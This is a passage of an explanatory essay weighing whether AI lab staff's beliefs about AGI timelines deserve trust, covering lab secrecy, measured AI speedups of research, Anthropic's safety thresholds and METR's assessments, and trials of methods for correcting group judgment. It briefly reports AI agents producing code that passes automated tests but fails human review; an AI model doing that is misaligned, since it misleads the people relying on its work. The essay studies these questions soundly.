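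Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", though he gave no figures. If owning shares made people complacent, senior staff should generally be the least worried, because they tend to own the most. They may be more worried because they have seen more evidence. But they also tend to have joined earlier, when the company was smaller and perhaps more selective about beliefs, and a reputation for taking the risk seriously may have helped them get promoted. Comparing senior and junior staff who joined in the same year, and asking what they believed before they arrived, would help separate these explanations.

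### Secrecy

Amodei's circle was secretive even before Anthropic existed. According to The Information, Amodei pushed for reviews of whether publishing research would be dangerous when OpenAI still encouraged staff to share it. He also made much of his team's code and many of its Slack channels private. He wrote memos on a computer with no network connection and gave colleagues printed copies.

Before OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model it released in 2020, Amodei's safety team worried that it might reach AGI. 赵 recounts that this worry delayed negotiations over a $1 billion investment by Microsoft for months. A former OpenAI executive said the team felt like a priesthood. Neither account gives the probability of AGI that the team had in mind, so no one can tell how good its judgment was. GPT-3 was nowhere near AGI, which makes the team look like a small, closed group that frightened itself,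 but even a 2% chance of AGI might have justified a delay.

Several people have said that OpenAI later restricted what its staff could publish. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on research into the risks of AGI and growing influence by the company's communications and lobbying staff. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Brundage also gave publishing constraints as one reason for leaving. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critic alleges that Anthropic's severance agreements contained concealed clauses against disparaging the company, and that Anthropic backed down only after the public had criticised OpenAI for something similar.

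Dismissals can discourage disagreement whatever the employer's reason for them. CNN reported that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed allowing pornographic content in ChatGPT. OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male employee and said her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the accusation "absolutely false". Colleagues who don't know which account is true may keep quiet. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers that autumn over their handling of sensitive information may have had the same effect.

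Yet staff at both companies express alarming opinions in public. In July 2026, Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist were among more than 1,100 lab employees who signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Fortune (2026). Hubinger and Marks answered Coxon under their own names while still employed. Secrecy at these companies seems to restrict evidence more than opinions. Outsiders can read Hubinger's estimate, for instance, but not any unpublished results that influenced it.

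### The echo-chamber charge

In an April 2025 forum post, *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a sceptic described people who predict AGI soon, including some outside AI labs, as insular, intolerant of disagreement and closed to even gentle criticism. The sceptic wrote that they seemed like "a group of people just saying increasingly small numbers to each other".

Some of those numbers would shrink without any drift in belief. Someone who has predicted since 2020 that AGI will arrive in 2030 would have said it was ten years away in 2020, five in 2025 and four in 2026. Drift is a more plausible explanation when the predicted date keeps getting earlier, though that could also be a sound response to better models.

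The sceptic's technical evidence is now badly out of date. The post cited ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that are easy for people, on which the best AI models then scored below 5%. A commenter suggested that scores might soon jump. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 95.8%, according to the ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The higher score doesn't answer the social criticism, since an insular group can be right about AI. But the comments are slight evidence against the claim that the community ignores its critics. Readers challenged the post's figures in detail, and the author conceded that it had been a mistake to compare AI progress with Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips. One reader also called part of the argument "somewhat disingenuous", which the author found unnecessarily hostile.

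The labs share a social world. The Post described Anthropic's staff, who call themselves "Ants", as a tight-knit group who feel they are working with the smartest people on the world's most urgent problems. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that many people in the industry now use words like "crunchtime" and "endgame" for the path toward AI that improves itself. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, colleagues had told him that the next year or two would be "crunch time for humanity". Such phrases can spread because people copy one another's mood or because they have all noticed the same change.

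Staff also move between companies, as Coxon and Anthropic's founders did. New arrivals have seen how another lab works, which makes each lab less insular. But the labs also become less independent of one another, so agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI is weaker evidence than agreement between two groups that had never exchanged people.

The heads of AI companies still disagree in public. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind disagreed about the pace of AI, and Amodei told Bloomberg that "we're on the precipice" (Fortune, 2026). After more than two dozen interviews with Amodei and people who know him, Big Technology described his timeline as shorter than many others'. The Information reported that the chief executives of Microsoft and Meta, which also build AI models, have criticised Amodei directly or indirectly. It said his critics variously thought he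 had too much power, was too gloomy about AI's risks or exaggerated the dangers of open-source models. Some of them are competitors, whose criticism may reflect their own interests.

These disputes show that people in the industry don't simply repeat one leader's opinions. But all the labs could still share an error, because people who argue over whether AGI is two years away or five could all be wrong by decades. Comparing employees' forecasts before and after they change labs could help show how much their colleagues influence them. If the forecasts moved toward the new lab's usual view within a few months, without any new result to explain the change, the new colleagues would be the most likely cause.

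## Lab staff's estimates of AI speedup compared with measurements

Anyone with access to a lab's work can check now whether AI already makes its staff faster, as claimed, whereas they would have to wait years to check a forecast. These claims also affect safety. In February 2026 Anthropic relied mainly on the impressions of 16 employees when it judged that one of its models could not automate AI research.

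### Timing developers with and without AI

In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to shorten the work by 24%, while economists predicted 39% and machine learning researchers 38%. Afterwards, the programmers thought AI had saved them 20% of their time. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

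The programmers had just done the work themselves, yet they were wrong about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down. The economists, who did not use the tools every day, were even further off. But the trial was small and the tools are now old. The programmers also knew their code so well that AI could help them less than it would help a newcomer.

METR (2025) describes a follow-up that suggests how the mistake could arise. METR ran an AI agent on a few of the trial's tasks, and the agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review. A programmer may remember how quickly a working draft appeared but forget the time spent repairing it.

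METR began a larger trial later that year and reported new data in February (METR, 2026). Programmers returning from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thought the real speedup was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Suppose AI halves the time for five of a programmer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the programmer submits only the tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will find no speedup.

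METR therefore started looking for designs in which nobody has to give up AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Participants couldn't hold back tasks, because there was only one. But the result compares two models and doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI. It also comes from a pilot on a single task with an easily measured goal.

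### Anthropic's survey of 132 staff

In August 2025, a month after METR published its first trial, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work and that it made them 50% more productive. They estimated that the gain had been 20% a year earlier. About one in seven thought AI had more than doubled their productivity.

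The company recorded a 67% rise in code changes merged per person per day when its engineers adopted Claude Code, its programming tool. That roughly fits the estimated 50% gain, but the measure counts a trivial fix the same as an important one.

Staff reported spending slightly less time on most kinds of task while producing considerably more. Some spent longer, often because they had to clean up or understand Claude's code. Staff also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it. If a team's output rose from 100 units to 150, and the survey's percentages applied to output, about 24 of the 50 extra units would be work that nobody would have done before, such as dashboards and small repairs. This work may be useful, but staff had presumably skipped it because other work mattered more.

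Anthropic acknowledged METR's trial and suggested why its own staff might do better. In the trial, AI had struggled with large codebases that the programmers knew well and with work that relied on unwritten knowledge, and Anthropic's engineers said they did such tasks themselves. Choosing tasks well should help, but METR's programmers could also choose not to use AI on any task where METR allowed it, and they still misjudged how it affected their speed. Anthropic conceded that misperception might explain part of the time savings its staff reported.

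### Sixteen answers and a safety judgment

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The argument rested primarily on a survey of 16 staff, because the model had already scored near the maximum on most of the company's tests of autonomy. In May, METR examined the survey closely in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

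The key question for the 16 employees was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest estimate they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which covered both a 1% chance and a 45% chance. Anthropic could therefore have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold even if all 16 had thought the chance was 40%.

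Anthropic did report that, but five of the 16 had first answered differently. After contacting those five, the company wrote that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. METR said an accurate summary would have stated that one person had not answered directly and that the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. METR dropped this objection from an updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

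Anthropic questioned only those five, repeating the mistake of physicists who look for faults only when a result surprises them. Some of the other eleven may have misread the question too, but nobody asked them. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, and these contained no sign of strong pressure. It also noted that the survey's title named the safety level at issue, and that one table had questions about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Both could have nudged staff towards saying the model was less capable.

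METR still agreed that the risk was very low. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Its own tests persuaded it, along with the absence of public reports, after several months of public use, that the model had automated any important field of research. Anthropic did not have the evidence from public use when it released the model. The staff were probably right about Opus 4.6, but their answers were weak evidence of this to an outsider.

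METR also questioned whether replacing a researcher was the right threshold. If AI ran every experiment and analysed every result while people only chose the direction, research could speed up enormously without AI fully replacing anyone.

### A fourfold gain in productivity

In spring 2026, Anthropic reported that its staff estimated their productivity gain from a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, at about fourfold. The figure appeared in the model's system card, a document describing the lab's tests of the model. Anthropic wrote that it took the estimate seriously and that the estimate matched its own experience. It also estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would require a gain roughly ten times larger.

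Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what the figure meant. Anthropic had not published the survey's wording, and "four times more productive" can describe several quite different situations.

Suppose an engineer spends 20 hours a week writing code and 20 hours on other work such as meetings, reading results and deciding what to try next. If AI makes the coding four times faster and does nothing for the rest, the engineer can finish the same work in 25 hours instead of 40, which is 1.6 times faster overall. If the engineer keeps coding for 20 hours a week instead, the amount of code quadruples, but the number of good decisions about what to try may not change.

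Research progress rises by less again, because ideas also need computing power to test them. The Redwood post suggests a rough formula for this:

pace of research = (speed of labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

Each quantity here is a multiple of its old level. If everyone at the lab works 1.6 times as fast with the same computers, research goes 1.6^0.55, or about 1.3, times as fast. The post also assumes that two-thirds of AI progress comes from research and the rest from training models with more computing power. Overall progress is then 2/3 × 1.3 + 1/3, or 1.2 times the old pace.

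| What someone measures at this imaginary lab | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Writing code | 4 |
| Doing the same week's work | 1.6 |
| Research | 1.3 |
| Overall progress in AI capabilities | 1.2 |

An employee who reported any of the four would be telling the truth, so a large gap between staff estimates and the pace of progress is not by itself a sign that the staff are deluded.

The post's preferred measure is how many times faster staff would have to work, across all their tasks, to make up for losing AI. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the post, guessed about 1.55 for Mythos Preview and thought well-informed Anthropic staff would give an answer closer to 1.5 than to 4. A fourfold speedup in this sense would be worth more than four times as many staff, since extra people have to coordinate. By the formula, it would make overall progress about 1.75 times faster, close to the doubling that Anthropic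 treats as dramatic. Doubling overall progress would take a speedup of about 5.3 by the formula, or about 8 according to a separate model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. Both are far below the roughly 40 that Anthropic's statement suggested.

The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt also considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour. With those values, a fourfold gain in labour would speed up progress by 1.3 to 2.1 times. But he did state what evidence would change his mind: if the fourfold gain turned out to be real in his sense, his median forecast for AI that fully automates coding would move from four years away to about 1.3 years away.

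Later figures from Anthropic have the same ambiguity. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but said this almost certainly overstated the true gain. METR nevertheless argued in a note that the increase made it plausible that researchers had become more than twice as productive. Wilmers and colleagues found that attention had become the scarce resource. By August, AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and even non-technical staff would have needed half their week to read everything their agents wrote. Beyond some point, more of this output adds little because nobody has time to use it.

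### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. Anthropic then let METR examine the question from inside the company (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

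METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest published look by an outside group at whether a lab is speeding up. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. They read employee survey results too, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). They saw scores for unreleased models but did not try the models.

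Their main public evidence was Anthropic's version of an index designed by Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 with how fast they had risen from March 2024 to October 2025. It dated unreleased models by when most staff could first use them, since a model can speed up research inside a lab well before its public release.

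| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

The interval in the first row understates the uncertainty in the index. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty can move the estimate anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR thought most of the alternative distributions fitted the data about equally well.

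The lower figure for all developers is harder to interpret. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's later improvement look too steep, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. A slow period before late 2025 could also exaggerate the change, though the newest unreleased models made a lasting acceleration look more likely than a single jump.

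METR's overall judgment also drew on other evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted, so readers have to take more on trust than they would with a published experiment. Most but not all of the team agreed on a doubling.

The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. METR has seen code pass its tests but fail human review, which is a reason to doubt that progress on other tasks has been equally fast.

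The evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

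### How the staff's estimates compare

METR's figure for the overall pace was close to Anthropic's own. Brinsa writes that the private version of the August report gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low. In that version, Anthropic also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "not yet by a factor of 2". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research.

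This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements, because METR used Anthropic's data and interviewed its staff. But METR did its own analysis and drew its own conclusions, and it disagreed with Anthropic about the models the company had on an earlier date, 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that those models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

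Individual staff gave much higher estimates in informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. People who vote in such polls may be the most enthusiastic users.

The figures of twelve and two are not necessarily inconsistent. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backwards from METR's result to estimate how much labour has sped up. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. If overall progress has doubled while training compute has grown at its old rate, algorithms must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, a range Cotra widened to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally, labour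 has to speed up by the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raised the estimate to about 10 because easy ideas run out faster when research goes faster.

The match with the staff's 12 is close, but the calculation could have given very different answers. By the Redwood formula, working 12 times faster would triple the pace of progress, which is more than METR estimated but within the range that would not have surprised it. With the other exponents Greenblatt considered, doubling progress could take a labour speedup of about 4 to 21 times. Nobody has timed Anthropic's staff with and without AI, so their estimates of their own speedup have not been checked.

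Outsiders' estimates of overall progress were less accurate than the lab's. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speedup that year of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Anthropic had put the speedup at 1.5 times or more in a system card about six weeks before METR's report. Mowshowitz asks why anyone was surprised, when people at the labs had been saying all along that what they saw internally pointed to short timelines.

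This is the best evidence so far that lab staff's beliefs are informative. The scores of released models alone were consistent with a single jump followed by normal progress, while the internal scores looked like a lasting change. Many outsiders moved toward the lab's view after a particular result appeared, as people learning from evidence would. But they learned of the result from METR's summary, since they could not see most of the evidence themselves.

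### Counting the tasks that AI agents complete

A lab could also record how often its AI agents complete the tasks that staff give them. Because this record would track particular tasks, it would depend less on anyone's general impression of being faster. However, it would not measure how much time the agents saved, if any.

In a hypothetical lab, agents complete 25% of these tasks in spring and 50% in autumn. A researcher there does only three-hour tasks, checking an agent's attempt takes 15 minutes, and a failed attempt is worthless. In spring the average task would take the researcher 2.5 hours instead of 3, a speedup of 1.2 times. In autumn it would take 1.75 hours, a speedup of only 1.7 times, even though the success rate had doubled. Real researchers also do longer tasks, on which agents probably fail more often, and can sometimes use parts of a failed attempt.

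The record would also cover only tasks that staff chose to delegate. If researchers learned between spring and autumn which tasks agents do well, the success rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same. If growing trust led researchers to delegate harder tasks, it would understate the agents' improvement. Giving each new model the same set of old tasks would separate changes in the agents from changes in what staff delegate.

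### Thresholds and the direction of error

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra says Anthropic meets this threshold when it sees or expects capabilities advancing at twice their fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and automated research plausibly explains the speedup. Cotra read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already met the threshold.

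In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in a filing for its stock market listing, it said that the company had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the company.

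In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) rejected the system card's judgment on automated research and called it gaslighting, because METR had estimated a speedup of about 1.9 times only days earlier. He accepted the card's conclusion about biological weapons and, tentatively, its conclusion that the risk from misaligned behaviour was low. He also complained that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data for such decisions and then goes by "vibes", though he thinks the decisions are usually good.

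The accusation of gaslighting is hard to sustain, because the company announced the opposite conclusion about itself the next day. The objection is stronger against the practice of asking whether one model meets a threshold that concerns the pace of a whole company. A new model can hardly have caused the progress that led to it, so the answer will tend to be reassuring. Greenblatt had criticised the Mythos Preview card for similar reasoning. He argued that if weaker models have already sped up research a good deal, we should expect a stronger one to speed it up more.

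Lab staff have reasons both to overestimate and to underestimate how much AI speeds up their work. They may overestimate because people tend to be proud of a product they build, and because those who have reorganised their working lives around AI may not want to hear that it saves them little time. They may underestimate because a high estimate can take a company past a safety threshold, which brings extra work and perhaps delay. The Slack polls were open to the upward bias and the survey of 16 to the downward one. The polls and the survey used different questions about different models, so the difference in their results doesn't prove that either bias affected the answers. Anthropic could test for these biases by asking similar staff the same precise question twice, once as part of a safety decision and once as ordinary workplace research.

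Outside evaluators can be biased too. In a survey of how much value people get from AI, METR (2026) found that its own staff gave lower answers than any other group it studied. METR suspected that its staff were influenced by its earlier findings about overestimated productivity. Those findings were a good reason for caution, but they came from the tools of early 2025. METR's staff may have kept discounting other people's estimates after the tools improved, which would help explain why its team did not expect the acceleration it found at Anthropic.

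## Trials of methods meant to correct group judgment

METR's failure to expect the acceleration at Anthropic suggests that knowing about one bias doesn't protect people from another. Psychologists, intelligence agencies and companies have tried more formal ways of correcting a group's judgment, such as appointing someone to disagree, combining opinions by a fixed rule or asking outsiders. Researchers have tested several of these in controlled trials, though mostly with volunteers whose careers did not depend on the answer.

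### Appointed dissent

A devil's advocate argues against a group's preferred view at the group's request, whatever the advocate privately thinks. In a variant called dialectical inquiry, the advocate must also propose an alternative. Either method should help most in a group whose members keep their doubts to themselves.

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found, as De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise it, that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared three kinds of devil's advocate with someone who really disagreed. The group knew that the first advocate agreed with the assigned argument and that the second did not, and it did not know the third's real opinion. Groups with a real dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with any of the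 three advocates. According to Nemeth's account in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), real and appointed dissenters made identical arguments, so the quality of the arguments can't explain the difference.

These findings are compatible, since a devil's advocate may be better than silence but worse than a colleague who sincerely disagrees. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that sincere disagreement stimulates other people's thinking, whereas nobody can properly argue with a person who is pretending. In an earlier experiment, people who heard a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view. A lab that stages a debate about its timelines could therefore become more confident without learning anything.

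De Dreu and Weingart also cite research in which teams made better decisions when their members had favoured different options before the discussion. This suggests that a lab should employ a few people who truly expect slow progress, and listen to them. But if hiring has filtered such people out, a devil's advocate may be the only dissenter available.

Another method, the premortem, asks everyone to imagine that a plan has failed and write down why. This gives people a way to mention doubts without seeming disloyal. In a 1989 experiment, Mitchell, Russo and Pennington examined how many explanations people produced and of what kind, but not whether the explanations were right. Supporters of the premortem still often cite the experiment as evidence that the method makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. In 2010 Veinott, Klein and Wiggins had students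 assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Those who imagined its failure lost more confidence in it than those who listed pros and cons, which is an improvement only if they had been overconfident.

There is even less evidence on belief red teams, groups whose job is to attack an organisation's conclusions. No well-known controlled trial has tested whether having one makes an organisation's beliefs more accurate. The closest substitute is the experiments on devil's advocates, which suggest choosing red-team members who already doubt the conclusion.

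### Competing hypotheses

Other methods try to improve each analyst's reasoning. After their failures over Iraq, American and British intelligence agencies trained analysts in structured techniques, including the analysis of competing hypotheses. An analyst draws a table with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, and rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation, from −2 to +2. The analyst then adds up only the negative ratings and chooses the explanation with the least evidence against it.

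This rule can go badly wrong. Suppose four pieces of evidence strongly support explanation A and a fifth strongly conflicts with it. Explanation B gets mild support from one piece and mild conflict from another, and the other three are neutral. A scores −2 and B scores −1, so the method ranks B first, although A has far more evidence in its favour.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the technique on 50 British intelligence analysts, after training a randomly chosen half of them to use it. The analysts had to judge which of four imaginary tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common each of 12 characteristics was in each tribe. The right answer was the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46%.

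| What analysts did | Trained in the technique | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all the relevant evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well each piece distinguished the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Took account of the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the likeliest tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The training directed analysts' attention to the evidence and away from the population shares, which the technique doesn't use. The correct probabilities imply that the 12 characteristics alone fit the Conda (30% of the population) and the Acanda (only 5%) about equally well. An analyst who ignored the population shares could therefore have handled all the evidence correctly and still been unable to choose between the two.

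The technique might still have helped with the aluminium tubes, because analysts using it are supposed to set aside evidence that fits every explanation equally well, such as Iraq's secrecy about the purchase. But the trained analysts in the experiment often applied it inconsistently, and only five of the 25 based their conclusions on the negative ratings alone, as the technique requires. The trained analysts were also fairly new to the job and had only half a day's training, so experienced users might do better.

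*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) examined the probabilities the same analysts gave and found that the untrained group was slightly more accurate. Many analysts had given the four tribes probabilities that didn't add up to 100%. Correcting this and then averaging the analysts' answers reduced the error by 61%. These analysts had worked alone, and averaging would do less for colleagues who had spent a year discussing the same question.

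### Delphi rounds and weighted experts

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to let experts learn from each other without deferring to each other. Each expert sends an estimate and reasons to an organiser, who returns an anonymous summary. The experts then revise their estimates, usually two or three times, and the organiser reports the median. An engineer forecasting a date can see that a colleague expects a much later one, and why, but not whether that colleague is the chief executive or an intern.

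Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on the Delphi method in 1999. The method was more accurate than an average of separate estimates in 12 comparisons, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. It was more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. Most experiments used students and short questions with known answers. Answers converge over the rounds whether or not they become more accurate, as in the experiments where people saw one another's estimates. Asking for reasons is probably important because it gives people something other than the median to respond to.

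Delphi normally counts every expert equally. Roger Cooke, who found in his work on expert panels that agreement doesn't predict performance, devised a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers the organiser knows but they do not. For each quantity, an expert gives a low figure with a 5% chance of being too high, a middle figure that is equally likely to be too high or too low, and a high figure with a 5% chance of being too low. These figures divide the possible answers into four bands. If an expert is well calibrated, the true values for 20 test questions should fall about 1, 9, 9 and 1 to a band.

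Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss this pattern by at least as much by chance. The information score is higher for narrower ranges. The organiser multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, then scales the weights to add up to 100%. In this invented example, the calibration scores are calculated from the counts, and the information scores are assumed.

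| Expert | True values in each band | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 0.8 | 0.78 | 53% |
| B | 2, 7, 9, 2 | 0.57 | 1.2 | 0.68 | 46% |
| C | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 2.0 | 0.012 | 1% |

Expert C gave the narrowest ranges, but eight of the 20 true values fell outside them. If the three experts then put the chance of an AI milestone at 30% (A), 40% (B) and 90% (C), the simple average would be 53% and the weighted average 35%.

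In 2017, Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 professional studies. They weighted the experts by their answers to some of the test questions, then scored the panel on the rest. The weighted panel scored better than a simple average in 26 of the 33 studies. It did so by giving narrower ranges, although the weighted panels were somewhat less well calibrated than the simple averages. Cooke also had an interest in the outcome because he had developed the method.

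The method depends on having test questions that resemble the real one. A lab could easily write some about the next model's benchmark scores or how long a training run will take. But there are no past cases of superintelligence to base questions on, and in the 2022 forecasting tournament there was no sign that people with more accurate short-run forecasts shared a particular view of long-run risk. The weights would therefore be most useful for forecasts a year or two ahead.

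### Outside forecasters

Philip Tetlock, who had earlier tested Janis's theory of groupthink, spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he reported that they did little better than chance on many questions. According to Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*, people often struggled to beat simple statistical models even in their own fields. Forecasters who explained everything by one big idea did worst, particularly on long-range forecasts in their own speciality.

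Tetlock then helped run the Good Judgment Project, one of five teams that an American intelligence research agency funded from 2011 to compete at forecasting world events. The project randomly assigned thousands of volunteers to its methods to test them. Each year, about an hour of training in probability and common biases improved accuracy by 6% to 11%, according to a 2016 analysis by Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock. In the first year, volunteers in online teams were about 23% more accurate than those who worked alone, as Tetlock and Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015).

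The project also tracked everyone's scores and each year put the top 2% together in elite teams. If these people had only been lucky, their scores should have fallen back toward the average, but their scores improved. Tetlock's colleagues called the members of these teams superforecasters.

Discussion led groups astray in the earlier experiments, but these teams may have succeeded because their members' only shared task was to be accurate, and they learned within months whether they had been. They also had no product to defend and no boss whose forecast they had already heard. A lab could adopt the same scoring more easily than it could operate without a boss.

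The project's final gain came from how it combined forecasts. It gave more weight to people with good records and then moved the average further from 50%, a step called extremizing. If several people with different evidence all say 70%, their combined evidence justifies more than 70%. For example, squaring the odds turns 70% into 84%. This works only if the forecasters have different evidence. If a hundred lab employees say 70% because of the same internal demonstration, the evidence still supports only 70%, and extremizing would make the group overconfident.

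### The claim of a 30% advantage over spies

Nobody has made the comparison behind the best-known claim about superforecasters, which is that they beat intelligence analysts with access to secret information by 30%. Such a result would be a strong argument against deferring to insiders.

The number first appeared in a November 2013 newspaper column by David Ignatius. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, in *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community*, say they don't know what data Ignatius had seen. Both work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, so they had little reason to play down the project's success. The closest published result came later from Seth Goldstein, who managed the agency's programme. On 139 questions, the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than a prediction market in which intelligence analysts traded.

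technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, explain why this doesn't show that superforecasters beat analysts. The winning method drew on thousands of ordinary volunteers along with a few dozen superforecasters. It also weighted and extremized their forecasts, while the analysts' forecasts came from a thinly traded market. When Good Judgment's volunteers used a market too, they did about as well as the analysts. A simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse.

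A commenter on their article added that the analysts may have been forecasting outside their expertise. For example, a specialist on the Horn of Africa could have been trading on the price of the rouble as a break from work. Goldstein's comparison is therefore better evidence that a method of combining opinions works than that one kind of person forecasts better than another.

Researchers who looked for studies comparing skilled generalists with specialists found surprisingly few. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. In the only one that compared a crowd of each, an unpublished study, the forecasters did about 3% better. The researchers suspected that expertise matters more in a technical field such as machine learning, and superforecasters' later errors in predicting AI benchmark results fit that suspicion. Outside forecasters are still a useful check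 because they haven't been through a lab's hiring process and don't share its incentives. But if a panel of them disagrees with a lab about AI, the panel is not necessarily more accurate.

### Betting against colleagues

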